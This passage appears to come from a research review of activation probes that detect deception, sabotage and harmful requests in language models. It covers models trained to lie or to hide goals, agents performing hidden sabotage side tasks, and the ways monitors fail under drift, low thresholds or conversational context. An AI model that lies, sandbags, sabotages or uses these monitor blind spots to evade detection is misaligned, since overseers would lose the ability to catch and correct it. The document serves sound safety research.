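A probe can also pass every check on its training data while its builder misunderstands what it measures. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report that bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival.

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game prescribes |
|---|---|---|
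| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the builder has only honest conversations, which here means conversations with allies, and fits a probe to the secret bit. The prescribed answer equals the secret bit in all of these conversations, so a probe fitted to the prescribed answer would have exactly the same weights. Nothing in the training data determines which of the two the probe will track elsewhere. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the secret bit has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

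Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit in conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. The activations still encoded the bit, since a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations.

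Testing on additional honest conversations doesn't reveal the problem. Jayabahu fitted two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the wording of the system prompt. Both classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but their AUROCs with rivals were 0.080 and 0.986.

The remedy is to include labelled lies in the training data, but these are hard to get for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. The mixed probe in this comparison was also trained on about twice as many examples. Because the prompt states the secret bit, the probe could be detecting a stored copy of it. In a version where the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. However, the model in that version lied to rivals only part of the time.

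Apollo's training pairs have a related ambiguity, since they label the instruction and not the lie. If a model lies at a rate d_H after honest instructions and d_D after deceptive ones, the two labels agree on a share

½[(1 − d_H) + d_D]

of its own answers. With rates of 5% and 60%, they agree on 77.5%. Natarajan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.374 for Apollo's probe when people pressed the model to lie about facts it knew. A result below chance like this one doesn't establish that the model hid or lost the truth, though Jayabahu did not test whether confused labels caused it.

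### Models with hidden goals

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for lies that a model had learned in training. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false, and they argue that many earlier test models may not have met this condition. Researchers have often built such models from Llama 3.3 70B, which says it has a hidden objective even before anyone has given it one.

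They therefore trained 13 models that state their hidden belief in their private reasoning and deny it in their answers. The models are based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. One model behaves as though every user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence into French, but says it has no information about the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers kept only cases in which the reasoning showed the belief.

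The study tested Apollo's probe and one of its own, which reads the activation at the model's yes or no after the model is asked "did you lie in the last message?" The table shows medians across models.

| Probe | Lies on instruction: balanced accuracy | AUROC | Lies about a hidden goal: balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

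Both thresholds flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. If Apollo's probe also flags about 1% of honest answers here, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it catches only about 5% of the lies. The AUROC of 0.75 indicates that its scores still help distinguish lies from honest answers, but the threshold is in the wrong place to make use of this.

The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret through instructions instead of training, Apollo's probe had an AUROC of only 0.68, so it detects this kind of lie poorly whether the model was trained or instructed to tell it. The follow-up probe had an AUROC of 0.90 or more in the same test, which suggests that training caused its decline on the trained models. A language model that read the trained models' private reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers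 had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

### More data and larger probes

The strongest results in favour of probes come from a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI. Nearly all of the transcripts contain enough information to show that a statement is false, such as a tool result that contradicts it. The same labels therefore work for any model that can follow the conversation. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

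About three quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?". Whether "Yes" or "No" is a lie depends on whether the earlier answer was honest. The data include all four combinations of an honest or dishonest answer followed by "Yes" or "No", so a probe can't do well just by recognising the word "Yes" or the earlier dishonesty. This addresses the kind of ambiguity that Jayabahu describes.

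Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe, all of which read six layers.

- The linear ensemble fits a separate linear probe to one token at each layer and averages the results.
- The network ensemble does the same with small neural networks.
- The covariance probe joins the six layers' activations at each token, compresses them to 64 numbers and computes the mean and covariance of those numbers over the tokens. It then classifies the transcript from both.
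- The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

The covariance probe estimates a covariance matrix, like a Mahalanobis detector, and applies shrinkage with α = 0.1. But it does so on only 64 numbers, already chosen by training on labels, so it avoids most of the difficulty of estimating a covariance in thousands of dimensions.

The researchers tested the probes on agents that had received a legitimate task and, in some runs, secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the activations once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes". Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever they have in common. On Qwen3.5-397B, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena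 tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions as text.

Probes trained on these data also recognised many lies that can't be identified from a transcript alone. They were tested on eight models that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for one that deliberately gives wrong answers to maths questions in English.

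Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not believe it has this goal when someone only asks about it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is reasonable, and results from a separate tool that translates activations into text supported it. But if a probe's failure can always be explained by the model lacking the belief, tests of this kind can hardly count as evidence against a probe.

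Another of the eight models steers business customers towards a particular cloud provider but behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a false-positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. An auditor who questions a model under the wrong conditions could therefore find nothing.

### Detection at low false-positive rates

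AUROCs near 0.98 do not show how many cases a probe catches at a strict threshold. The table shows the share of sabotage steps on SHADE-Arena that the four probes caught at a 1% false-positive rate, for two of the largest models.

| Probe | Parameters to fit for Kimi K3 | Caught, Nemotron-3 Ultra | Caught, Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 43,014 | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| Network ensemble | 11.0 million | 39.2% | 30.5% |
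| Covariance probe | 5.5 million | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Axial probe | 8.1 million | 29.9% | 61.2% |

On Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance probe caught the most, 73%, which was 25 to 28 percentage points more than a text monitor based on Kimi K3 across the two collections. The best probe for each agent also caught more than the agent did when reviewing its own actions. One commercial text monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, caught 65.1% on Kimi K3's runs, narrowly beating the best probe.

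The researchers set the thresholds for these rates on the same honest steps they used to measure false positives. Each of these models had more than 13,000 such steps, so chance probably has little effect on the rates, but they could change a lot if the agent's tasks changed. Because general questions produced too many false alarms in long runs on BashArena, the researchers asked specifically about a hidden side task, but someone building a monitor may not know which question to ask.

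Both rates are also per step. Qwen3.5-397B's runs on SHADE-Arena average about 31 steps. If false alarms were independent, 27% of honest runs of that length would contain at least one. False alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower this share. A monitor can also stop a sabotage attempt by catching any one of its steps, so it may catch more than 73% of attempts. Hollinsworth and colleagues name false positives as a possible obstacle to realistic use.

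The gap between ranking and detection is even larger for Zhang and colleagues' AgentDecept probe for false claims, which caught only 18.9% of deceptive runs at a 1% false-positive rate. With an AUROC of 0.979, it would have caught about 71% if the scores of honest and deceptive runs followed bell curves of equal width. A few honest turns must therefore have scored very high. Adding probes for concealment and evasive wording lowered the AUROC to 0.943 and the share caught to 17.9%. Other studies don't measure detection at such a low false-positive rate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), for example, reports AUROC and detection at a default threshold, and leaves strict false-positive limits to later work.

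### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in the model they read, in what they count as deception and in how they choose their test cases.

| Study | Model whose activations the probe reads | What counts as deceptive | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Concealment, sandbagging, lies in role-play | 0.96–0.999 |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Lies on instruction or under pressure | 0.69 (mean) |
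| Cooney and colleagues | Qwen, 27B | False denials of a hidden goal | 0.75 (median) |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Qwen, 27B | False denials of a hidden goal | 0.91 (median) |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Qwen3.5-397B | Steps after an agent begins a hidden side task | 0.987 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash | False claims in an agent's report | 0.979 |

Model size explains part of the difference. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues found that probes detect instructed lies better in more capable models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Hollinsworth and colleagues caught at most 14% of sabotage steps in a 2-billion-parameter model but 75% in a 27-billion-parameter one. Apollo's probe had an AUROC above 0.96 for sandbagging on Llama 3.3 70B but 0.518 on Gemma 2 9B. Size can't explain, however, why the two studies of hidden goals disagree, because they have seven behaviours in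 common and use models of the same size.

More training data may account for some of that disagreement. In the FAR.AI experiments on sabotage, performance was still improving at 153,000 transcripts. For hidden goals, however, a score that needs no training did as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The score compares how likely the model is to admit or deny having lied when asked. The improvement over Cooney and colleagues could therefore come largely from the questions or from the choice of test cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged, and honest denials that it had not flagged.

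Larger probes help only on some models. On Kimi K3, the covariance probe caught about four times as many sabotage steps as the linear ensemble, but on Nemotron-3 Ultra the linear ensemble did best. Someone building a monitor would need labelled examples from the monitored model to know which probe to use.

Unreliable labels make all these comparisons less certain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack enough examples they can confidently label deceptive or honest. When Cooney and colleagues checked one widely used set of conversations, an automated reviewer disputed the correct answer for 34% of the supposed lies.

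Most of the high scores come from models that researchers had instructed or trained to deceive. AgentDecept is closer to deception in ordinary use, because its agents had honest options and nobody told them to lie. Its probe missed about four in five deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it was applied to the activations of a second model that processed the transcripts. A probe on the agent that wrote the false report might do better, because that agent's activations could contain evidence that isn't in the text.

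## Representation drift: fixed detectors on changed models

When developers fine-tune a model, compress it or replace it with a new release, the same prompts produce different activations. A detector fitted on the old version may still be running. If it uses Mahalanobis distance, it responds to drift in every direction at once. A linear probe responds only to drift along its weight vector, but that drift can still multiply its false alarms without changing its AUROC.

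### How small drifts add up

Small changes across many coordinates can make a fixed detector flag far more normal inputs. If normal activations are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, a Mahalanobis detector that flags 1% of them has a threshold about 210 above their average squared distance, D². If a model update shifts the mean of every rescaled coordinate by 0.2 standard deviations, the change would be hard to notice in any one coordinate, but it raises the average D² by 4,096 × 0.2² ≈ 164. The threshold is then only about half a standard deviation above the new average, and the detector flags about 30% of normal inputs. If the update instead increases every coordinate's standard deviation by 2%, the average D² rises by about 4%, or 165, and the detector again flags about 30%.

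| Detector, set to flag 1% | Every mean moves by 0.2 standard deviations | Every spread grows by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, d = 64 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, d = 4,096 | 30% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis distance, d = 16,384 | 89% | 90% |
| Probe in a direction unrelated to the drift, any d | typically 0.6–1.7% | 1.1% |

In 4,096 dimensions, the same detector misses 98% of anomalies with Δ = 5 in a single direction. It is therefore far more sensitive to a slight change in every direction than to a large change in one. If drift shrinks the spread in every direction by 2%, the detector flags almost no normal inputs, and an anomaly has to be larger to reach the threshold.

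The drift of 0.2 in every coordinate has a total length of 0.2 × 64 = 12.8, but a probe in an unrelated direction typically picks up only 1/64 of it. But if drift along the probe's own direction raises all scores by one standard deviation, a threshold that was 2.33 standard deviations above the mean is now 1.33 above it, and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 9%. If all scores fall by one standard deviation, the false-positive rate drops to 0.04% and the probe misses more of the inputs it should flag. The AUROC stays the same in both cases because the order of the scores doesn't change.

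### Distance detectors are untested on updated models

No published study seems to have measured a Mahalanobis or density detector's false-positive rate before and after a model update. The studies of model updates all use probes. One of them also measured the drift itself, which gives an idea of how much drift a distance detector would encounter.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B (d = 4,096) on three datasets for 25 to 400 training steps and compared the average activation of harmless prompts before and after. With each coordinate scaled by its standard deviation, the average moved a distance of 16 to 59. If the coordinates were independent and Gaussian, the smallest shift would make a Mahalanobis detector with a 1% false-positive threshold flag more than two thirds of normal prompts, and the largest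 would make it flag all of them. Real coordinates are correlated, and the lengths of real activations vary more than in the Gaussian model, so the true rates could be quite different.

Nearly all of this movement was perpendicular to the direction of a probe for harmful requests. After 25 training steps on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the shift had a length of 29 and a cosine of −0.001 with the probe, and the probe's false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target. After 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety training dataset, the length was 51, the cosine was 0.041, and the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. A cosine of 0.041 means an angle of about 88 degrees, but a small component of a long shift can still move many prompts over the threshold.

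Two other experiments come close to testing a distance or density detector under drift. EleutherAI tested a normalizing flow on a fine-tuned Llama, and drift may be why the density score did poorly. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) tests a Mahalanobis monitor on changing recordings while the network stays fixed. Directions with little variance could dominate the distance and make the monitor "alert everything". Shrinking the covariance estimate reduced these alerts for one version of a speech detector, but many remained for a version trained on different data. The paper attributes the remaining alerts to recordings that really were new.

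A builder who has kept the reference prompts could correct much of the error from drift without labels, by running 1,000 of them through the updated model and computing a new mean. Sampling error in that mean adds only about d/n ≈ 4 to D², whereas the drift added 164. In the Gaussian example, this would bring the false-positive rate back to about 1.1%. Correcting for changes in spread and correlation would require a new threshold or a new covariance matrix, and estimating the matrix takes far more than 1,000 prompts.

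### Fine-tuning damages rankings more than compression does

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) is the largest test of fixed probes, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training sample. The probes used activations from Gemma 2 2B or Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information or requests that the model should refuse.

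Some of the updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs fewer resources to run. The others were light fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. QLoRA does the same with a quantised model.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Tests in which AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Tests in which AUROC ended below 0.70 |
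|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three families of methods | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, merged into the original weights | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The result depended heavily on the probe's task. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of the personal-information probes but in only 8% of tests of the refusal probes. Duan suggests that personal information may occupy directions with little variance, which fine-tuning displaces more easily. The comparison is not quite even, however, because two of the seven fine-tuning updates specifically trained the models to remove personal information from text.

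Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The activations still contained most of the information, but the old probes' weights no longer matched the direction in which the model represented the concept.

To repair a probe without labels, Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the new model and fitted a map A from the new activations to the old ones. The repaired probe computes

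w · (Ax′) + b,

where x′ is an activation of the new model and w and b are the original weights. In a set of 216 tests, 111 needed repair, and this realignment repaired all of them. Duan's standard for "repaired" was low, since a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC or exceed 0.70. But the typical results were much better than that. Personal-information probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

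### The false-positive rate can move on its own

Shire and Kim measured how many normal inputs a probe flags after a model update if nobody changes its threshold, which Duan did not report. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with a later public version while keeping the probe and the threshold. Their main results cover 18 cases from 16 updates of open models with up to 9 billion parameters.

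The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that case, which was the largest change in any of the 18 cases. None of these probes would have counted as stale under Duan's criteria.

The table shows six of the cases. Each ratio is an average over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first is not exactly 15.12 / 1.01.

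| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruction-tuned | × 17 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruction-tuned | × 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruction-tuned | × 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
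| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of training | × 1.06 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, version 0.1 to 0.2 | × 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the ten cases where the false-positive rate at least doubled, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, as one would expect if all the scores had risen. The update in the last row is more dangerous. After it, the probe missed nearly two thirds of the harmful prompts but raised almost no false alarms, which an operator might take for good news.

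The 18 cases form two groups of nine. All those in the first group start from a base model, and the rate at least doubled in eight of them. In the second group, eight start from a model that already had some instruction training, and the rate at least doubled in two of the nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The first round of instruction training might cause most of the change in the rate, but the difference between the groups could also come from the input format. Shire and Kim fed the first group plain text, and used the formatting that marks turns in a chat for the instruction-tuned models in the second. A looser threshold helped somewhat. With a target of 5%, the rate doubled in five of the 18 cases and halved in one.

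The extra false alarms are concentrated among harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The XSTest test set contains 250 of these, such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Halfway through Mistral 7B's layers, the probe flagged 5% of them before the update and 48% after it.

### Angles and similarity scores are poor guides

Measuring how much the activations have changed is not a reliable way to judge an old probe. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the probe's false-positive rate tripled even though the activations' CKA score was at least 0.993 at every layer. CKA is a standard similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry apart from rotation and scale.

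Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turns when a model is changed. Tsatsos compared four base models from the Llama and Qwen families with two successors of each, one instruction-tuned and one distilled (trained on reasoning written by a stronger model). The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the base model's probe on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

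A probe can still catch most anomalies after such a rotation. With Δ = 5, a probe that is 35 degrees off catches 96% of anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate, down from 99.6%. Tsatsos found that the probes kept even more of their separation than the cosine predicts, probably because part of the rotation was at right angles to their weights. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one that separates prompts starting with "How" from the rest, rotated by similar amounts.

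Tsatsos concludes from the AUROC that the probes are reusable. But at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of another set of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. An operator who reused the probes without setting a new threshold could therefore get many more false alarms.

Small changes to each coordinate can also add up to a large change in the whole vector. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each coordinate of text embeddings of length one. They describe this as a drift of about one degree and report that a toxicity probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to chance. In 896 dimensions, however, the noise has a length of 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees.

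The paper reports the same collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding. That can hardly be right, because a linear probe's scores would all shift by the same amount, and the small rescaling that follows could barely change their order. The experiment probably contains an error, so it provides little evidence about how real updates affect probes.

### Estimating the new rate and resetting the threshold

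In Shire and Kim's cases, most of the change in the false-positive rate came from changes in the mean and spread of the scores of harmless prompts. If these scores had mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their model replaces each old score s with

μ₁ + (s − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results exceed the old threshold.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the threshold flags 1% of them. Raising the mean by half a standard deviation increases the rate to 3.4%, and increasing the standard deviation by 20% raises it to 2.6%. Both changes together raise it to 6.4%, and correcting only the mean would then bring it down to 2.6%, still more than twice the original rate.

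Shire and Kim recorded their predictions before they scored the second group of updates. Across 63 combinations of update and layer, the model came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change 90% of the time, compared with 73% for a version that allowed only the mean to move. Most of these rates were easy to predict because they had barely changed. Of the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model predicted 17 correctly and the simpler version predicted nine. The model uses scores from after the update, so it can explain a change but not forecast it.

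The same idea gives a check that needs no labels. The operator keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold T, runs them through the new model and computes

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. G estimates the new false-positive rate divided by the old one, and the check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. The table compares it with other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group.

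| Check | Detected, when the rate had doubled or halved | Correctly passed, when it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC, by Duan's criteria | 2% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 92% | 90% |
| Counting the stored prompts above T | 94% | 89% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 97% | 54% |

Counting does about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. The more general Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to any change in the distribution of scores, including changes that leave the top 1% unchanged.

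If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can use the same stored prompts to choose a new threshold. With 1,000 prompts, this returned the rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases of the first group, averaged over many splits. For a single set of 1,000 prompts, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so the true rate can easily fall anywhere between 0.5% and 1.7% by chance alone.

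Resetting the threshold does not restore the probe's original detection rate. After the Mistral update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40%. The stored prompts must also still resemble current traffic.

### Why realignment can restore the ranking but not the rate

Shire and Kim also tried realignment, the repair that worked in all 111 of Duan's stale cases. They kept the old probe and threshold, and tried both a ridge map, which is a linear regression that penalises large weights, and a Procrustes map, which can only rotate or reflect the activations.

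The AUROC stayed acceptable in all 27 cases tested. But with the ridge map, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in every case, and with the Procrustes map it was off by that much in 13. Nine cases came from each of the two groups of public updates, and nine came from models fine-tuned for the study.

These findings don't contradict Duan's, because an AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a map restores the order of the scores perfectly but makes their spread 15% narrower. A threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless prompts would then flag about 0.3%. Regression often narrows the spread, since it pulls uncertain predictions towards the average. It is unclear whether this explains the ridge results. Shire and Kim had predicted how much each map would change the spread, and the prediction failed.

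The two studies also began with different problems. Fine-tuning had badly damaged many of the rankings in Duan's study, so there was damage for realignment to repair, while the rankings in Shire and Kim's cases were already intact. Shire and Kim's LoRA updates lowered the AUROC by a median of only 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's study, and Shire and Kim could not tell whether the model, the data or the amount of training caused the difference. An operator may need to realign first to recover the ranking, then set a new threshold to recover the false-positive rate.

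### Coordinates that survive a change of model

Another approach is to describe activations in a way that changes less when the model does. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a few hundred example texts as anchors and describe each input by its angle to every anchor:

s(x, a) = arccos( x·a / (‖x‖ ‖a‖) ).

With 300 anchors, an input becomes a list of 300 angles, whatever the model's dimension. The preferred version joins the activations of many layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so nobody has to match layers between models.

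A probe trained on one model's angles often works on a different model, even one from another developer. When the researchers used labelled data from several other models to choose which probe to transfer, the chosen probe kept an average of 85% to 99% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the target model, depending on the task. But some transfers clearly failed, such as a probe for whether a model will solve a maths problem, which had an AUROC of 0.524 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on that model's own angles.

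Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's experiment for updates of a single model. They trained probes on XSTest and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the average drop in AUROC over four variants of this fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Angles, six layers joined | Angles, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.033–0.042 | 0.040–0.074 |
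| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.001–0.012 | 0.065–0.130 |

On the larger model, angles from a single layer lost more than an ordinary probe in every variant. Much of the improvement on that model may therefore come from combining six layers rather than from the anchors. The experiment did not include an ordinary probe trained on all six layers, which would have settled this.

Recomputing the anchors' activations with the updated model did not reliably help either. Like Duan, the researchers did not report false-positive rates at a fixed threshold after an update, so anyone using a probe on these angles would still need to check its threshold.

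### Drift within one conversation

Activations can also drift while the weights stay the same, because a language model's representation of a statement depends on the text before it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this drift, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a linear probe on yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe reads the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" and predicts whether that answer is true.

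A prompt of three short exchanges was enough to reverse the probe's scores. In the prompt, the user announces that today is "opposite day", and the model gives two wrong answers as agreed. The probe then scored false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones. It had apparently learned which answer is appropriate in the conversation, which is usually the true one. Jayabahu demonstrated this kind of ambiguity with allies and rivals.

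Lampinen and colleagues then added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to follow the truth in both settings. They replayed two longer conversations, one in which a model comes to claim it is conscious and one in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe still worked on general science questions, but its scores reversed again on questions about the topic of the conversation.

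In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the scores switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Science-fiction stories had a much weaker effect. The researchers think the model's activations reflect the role it is playing rather than a lasting change in what it knows. Gemma's answers also changed. It answered 78% of the questions about chakras correctly in a fresh conversation and none after the long one. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one, so the problem may worsen as models grow.

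For a lie detector, this kind of drift is harder to deal with than a model update. Resetting the threshold cannot help when the order of the scores has reversed. Checks with stored prompts would probably miss the drift, because they normally run in a fresh conversation, and general questions kept their scores even in the long conversations. The study covers only a few conversations, most of them chosen to be extreme, so we don't know how often this happens in ordinary use.

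## Runtime alarms: false-alarm rates in agents and deployed products

If one request in 100,000 is harmful, a monitor that flags 1% of normal requests and catches 90% of harmful ones raises about 1,100 false alarms for every true one. To deal with this, an activation probe in Anthropic's production system sends suspicious exchanges to a second, slower classifier instead of refusing them outright.

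### Rare harm makes most alarms false

Out of 100,000 requests, this monitor flags about 1,000 normal ones and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones. If a share π of all requests is harmful, the share of alarms that are true is

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Here it is 0.09%. Better detection barely changes this, because even a monitor that caught every harmful request would raise 1,000 false alarms for each true one. For half of its alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about nine normal requests in a million.

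At a million requests a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms a day. If each one took five minutes to check, the product would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. Blocking flagged requests automatically would save that work but turn away the same 10,000 legitimate requests each day.

### Several checks in one task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and a monitor may check each step. If each check has a probability p of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability that a normal task with n checks sets off at least one alarm is

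1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, this is 40% for ten checks and 64% for twenty.

Checks within one task usually aren't independent, since an odd request can raise the score at every step. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the false-alarm rate per check then leaves the rate per task very uncertain. With ten checks at 5% each, the task rate could be anywhere from 5% if the alarms always coincide to 50% if they never do. Finding the actual rate requires measuring false alarms on whole tasks.

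To keep the false-alarm rate per task at 1%, the builder has to raise the threshold as the number of checks grows. This lowers the detection rate of a weak probe much more than that of a strong one. The table uses the Gaussian model from earlier sections and assumes that the anomaly appears in only one check. The last column also applies to a probe 60 degrees off the ideal direction when the true shift is Δ = 5.

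| Independent checks per task | False-positive rate allowed per check | Anomalies caught, Δ = 5 | Anomalies caught, Δ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.6% | 57% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 97% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 77% | 4% |

### How many normal cases a threshold needs

Suppose the builder scores m independent normal cases and puts the threshold at the highest score. The true false-positive rate can be above α only if none of the m cases came from the top share α of normal scores, which happens with probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this probability at or below δ, the builder needs

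m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

Certifying a false-alarm rate of 5% with 95% confidence (α = δ = 0.05) therefore takes at least 59 normal cases. The table shows how many cases lower rates require, and the number of false alarms per true alarm when one request in 100,000 is harmful and the monitor catches 90% of harmful requests.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per true alarm | Normal cases needed for 95% confidence |
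|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,556 | 59 |
| 1% | 1,111 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 111 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 11 | about 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 1.1 | about 300,000 |

These are minimums, and a threshold set with so few cases is usually stricter than necessary. On average, only 1 in 60 new normal cases scores above the highest of 59, so the false-alarm rate is 1.7% instead of 5%, and the monitor misses anomalies that a lower threshold would catch. With more normal cases, the builder can lower the threshold. In one test with 372 normal cases, Gao could set the threshold for a 5% rate at the twelfth-highest score.

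The formula counts independent cases, so ten attempts at the same task may count as little more than one. The guarantee holds only for traffic similar to the calibration set, and it doesn't indicate how many anomalies the monitor will catch.

### Four monitors at fixed thresholds

Gao applied these rules to four existing tests. For each, Gao built monitors that used text features, activations or both, set thresholds for false-positive rates of 5% and 10% on separate calibration data, and then scored the test cases. The table's first two rows show monitors that combine text features with activations, and the last two show monitors that use activations alone.

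| Test | What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Caught at the 5% setting | Caught at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| LASR | Whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

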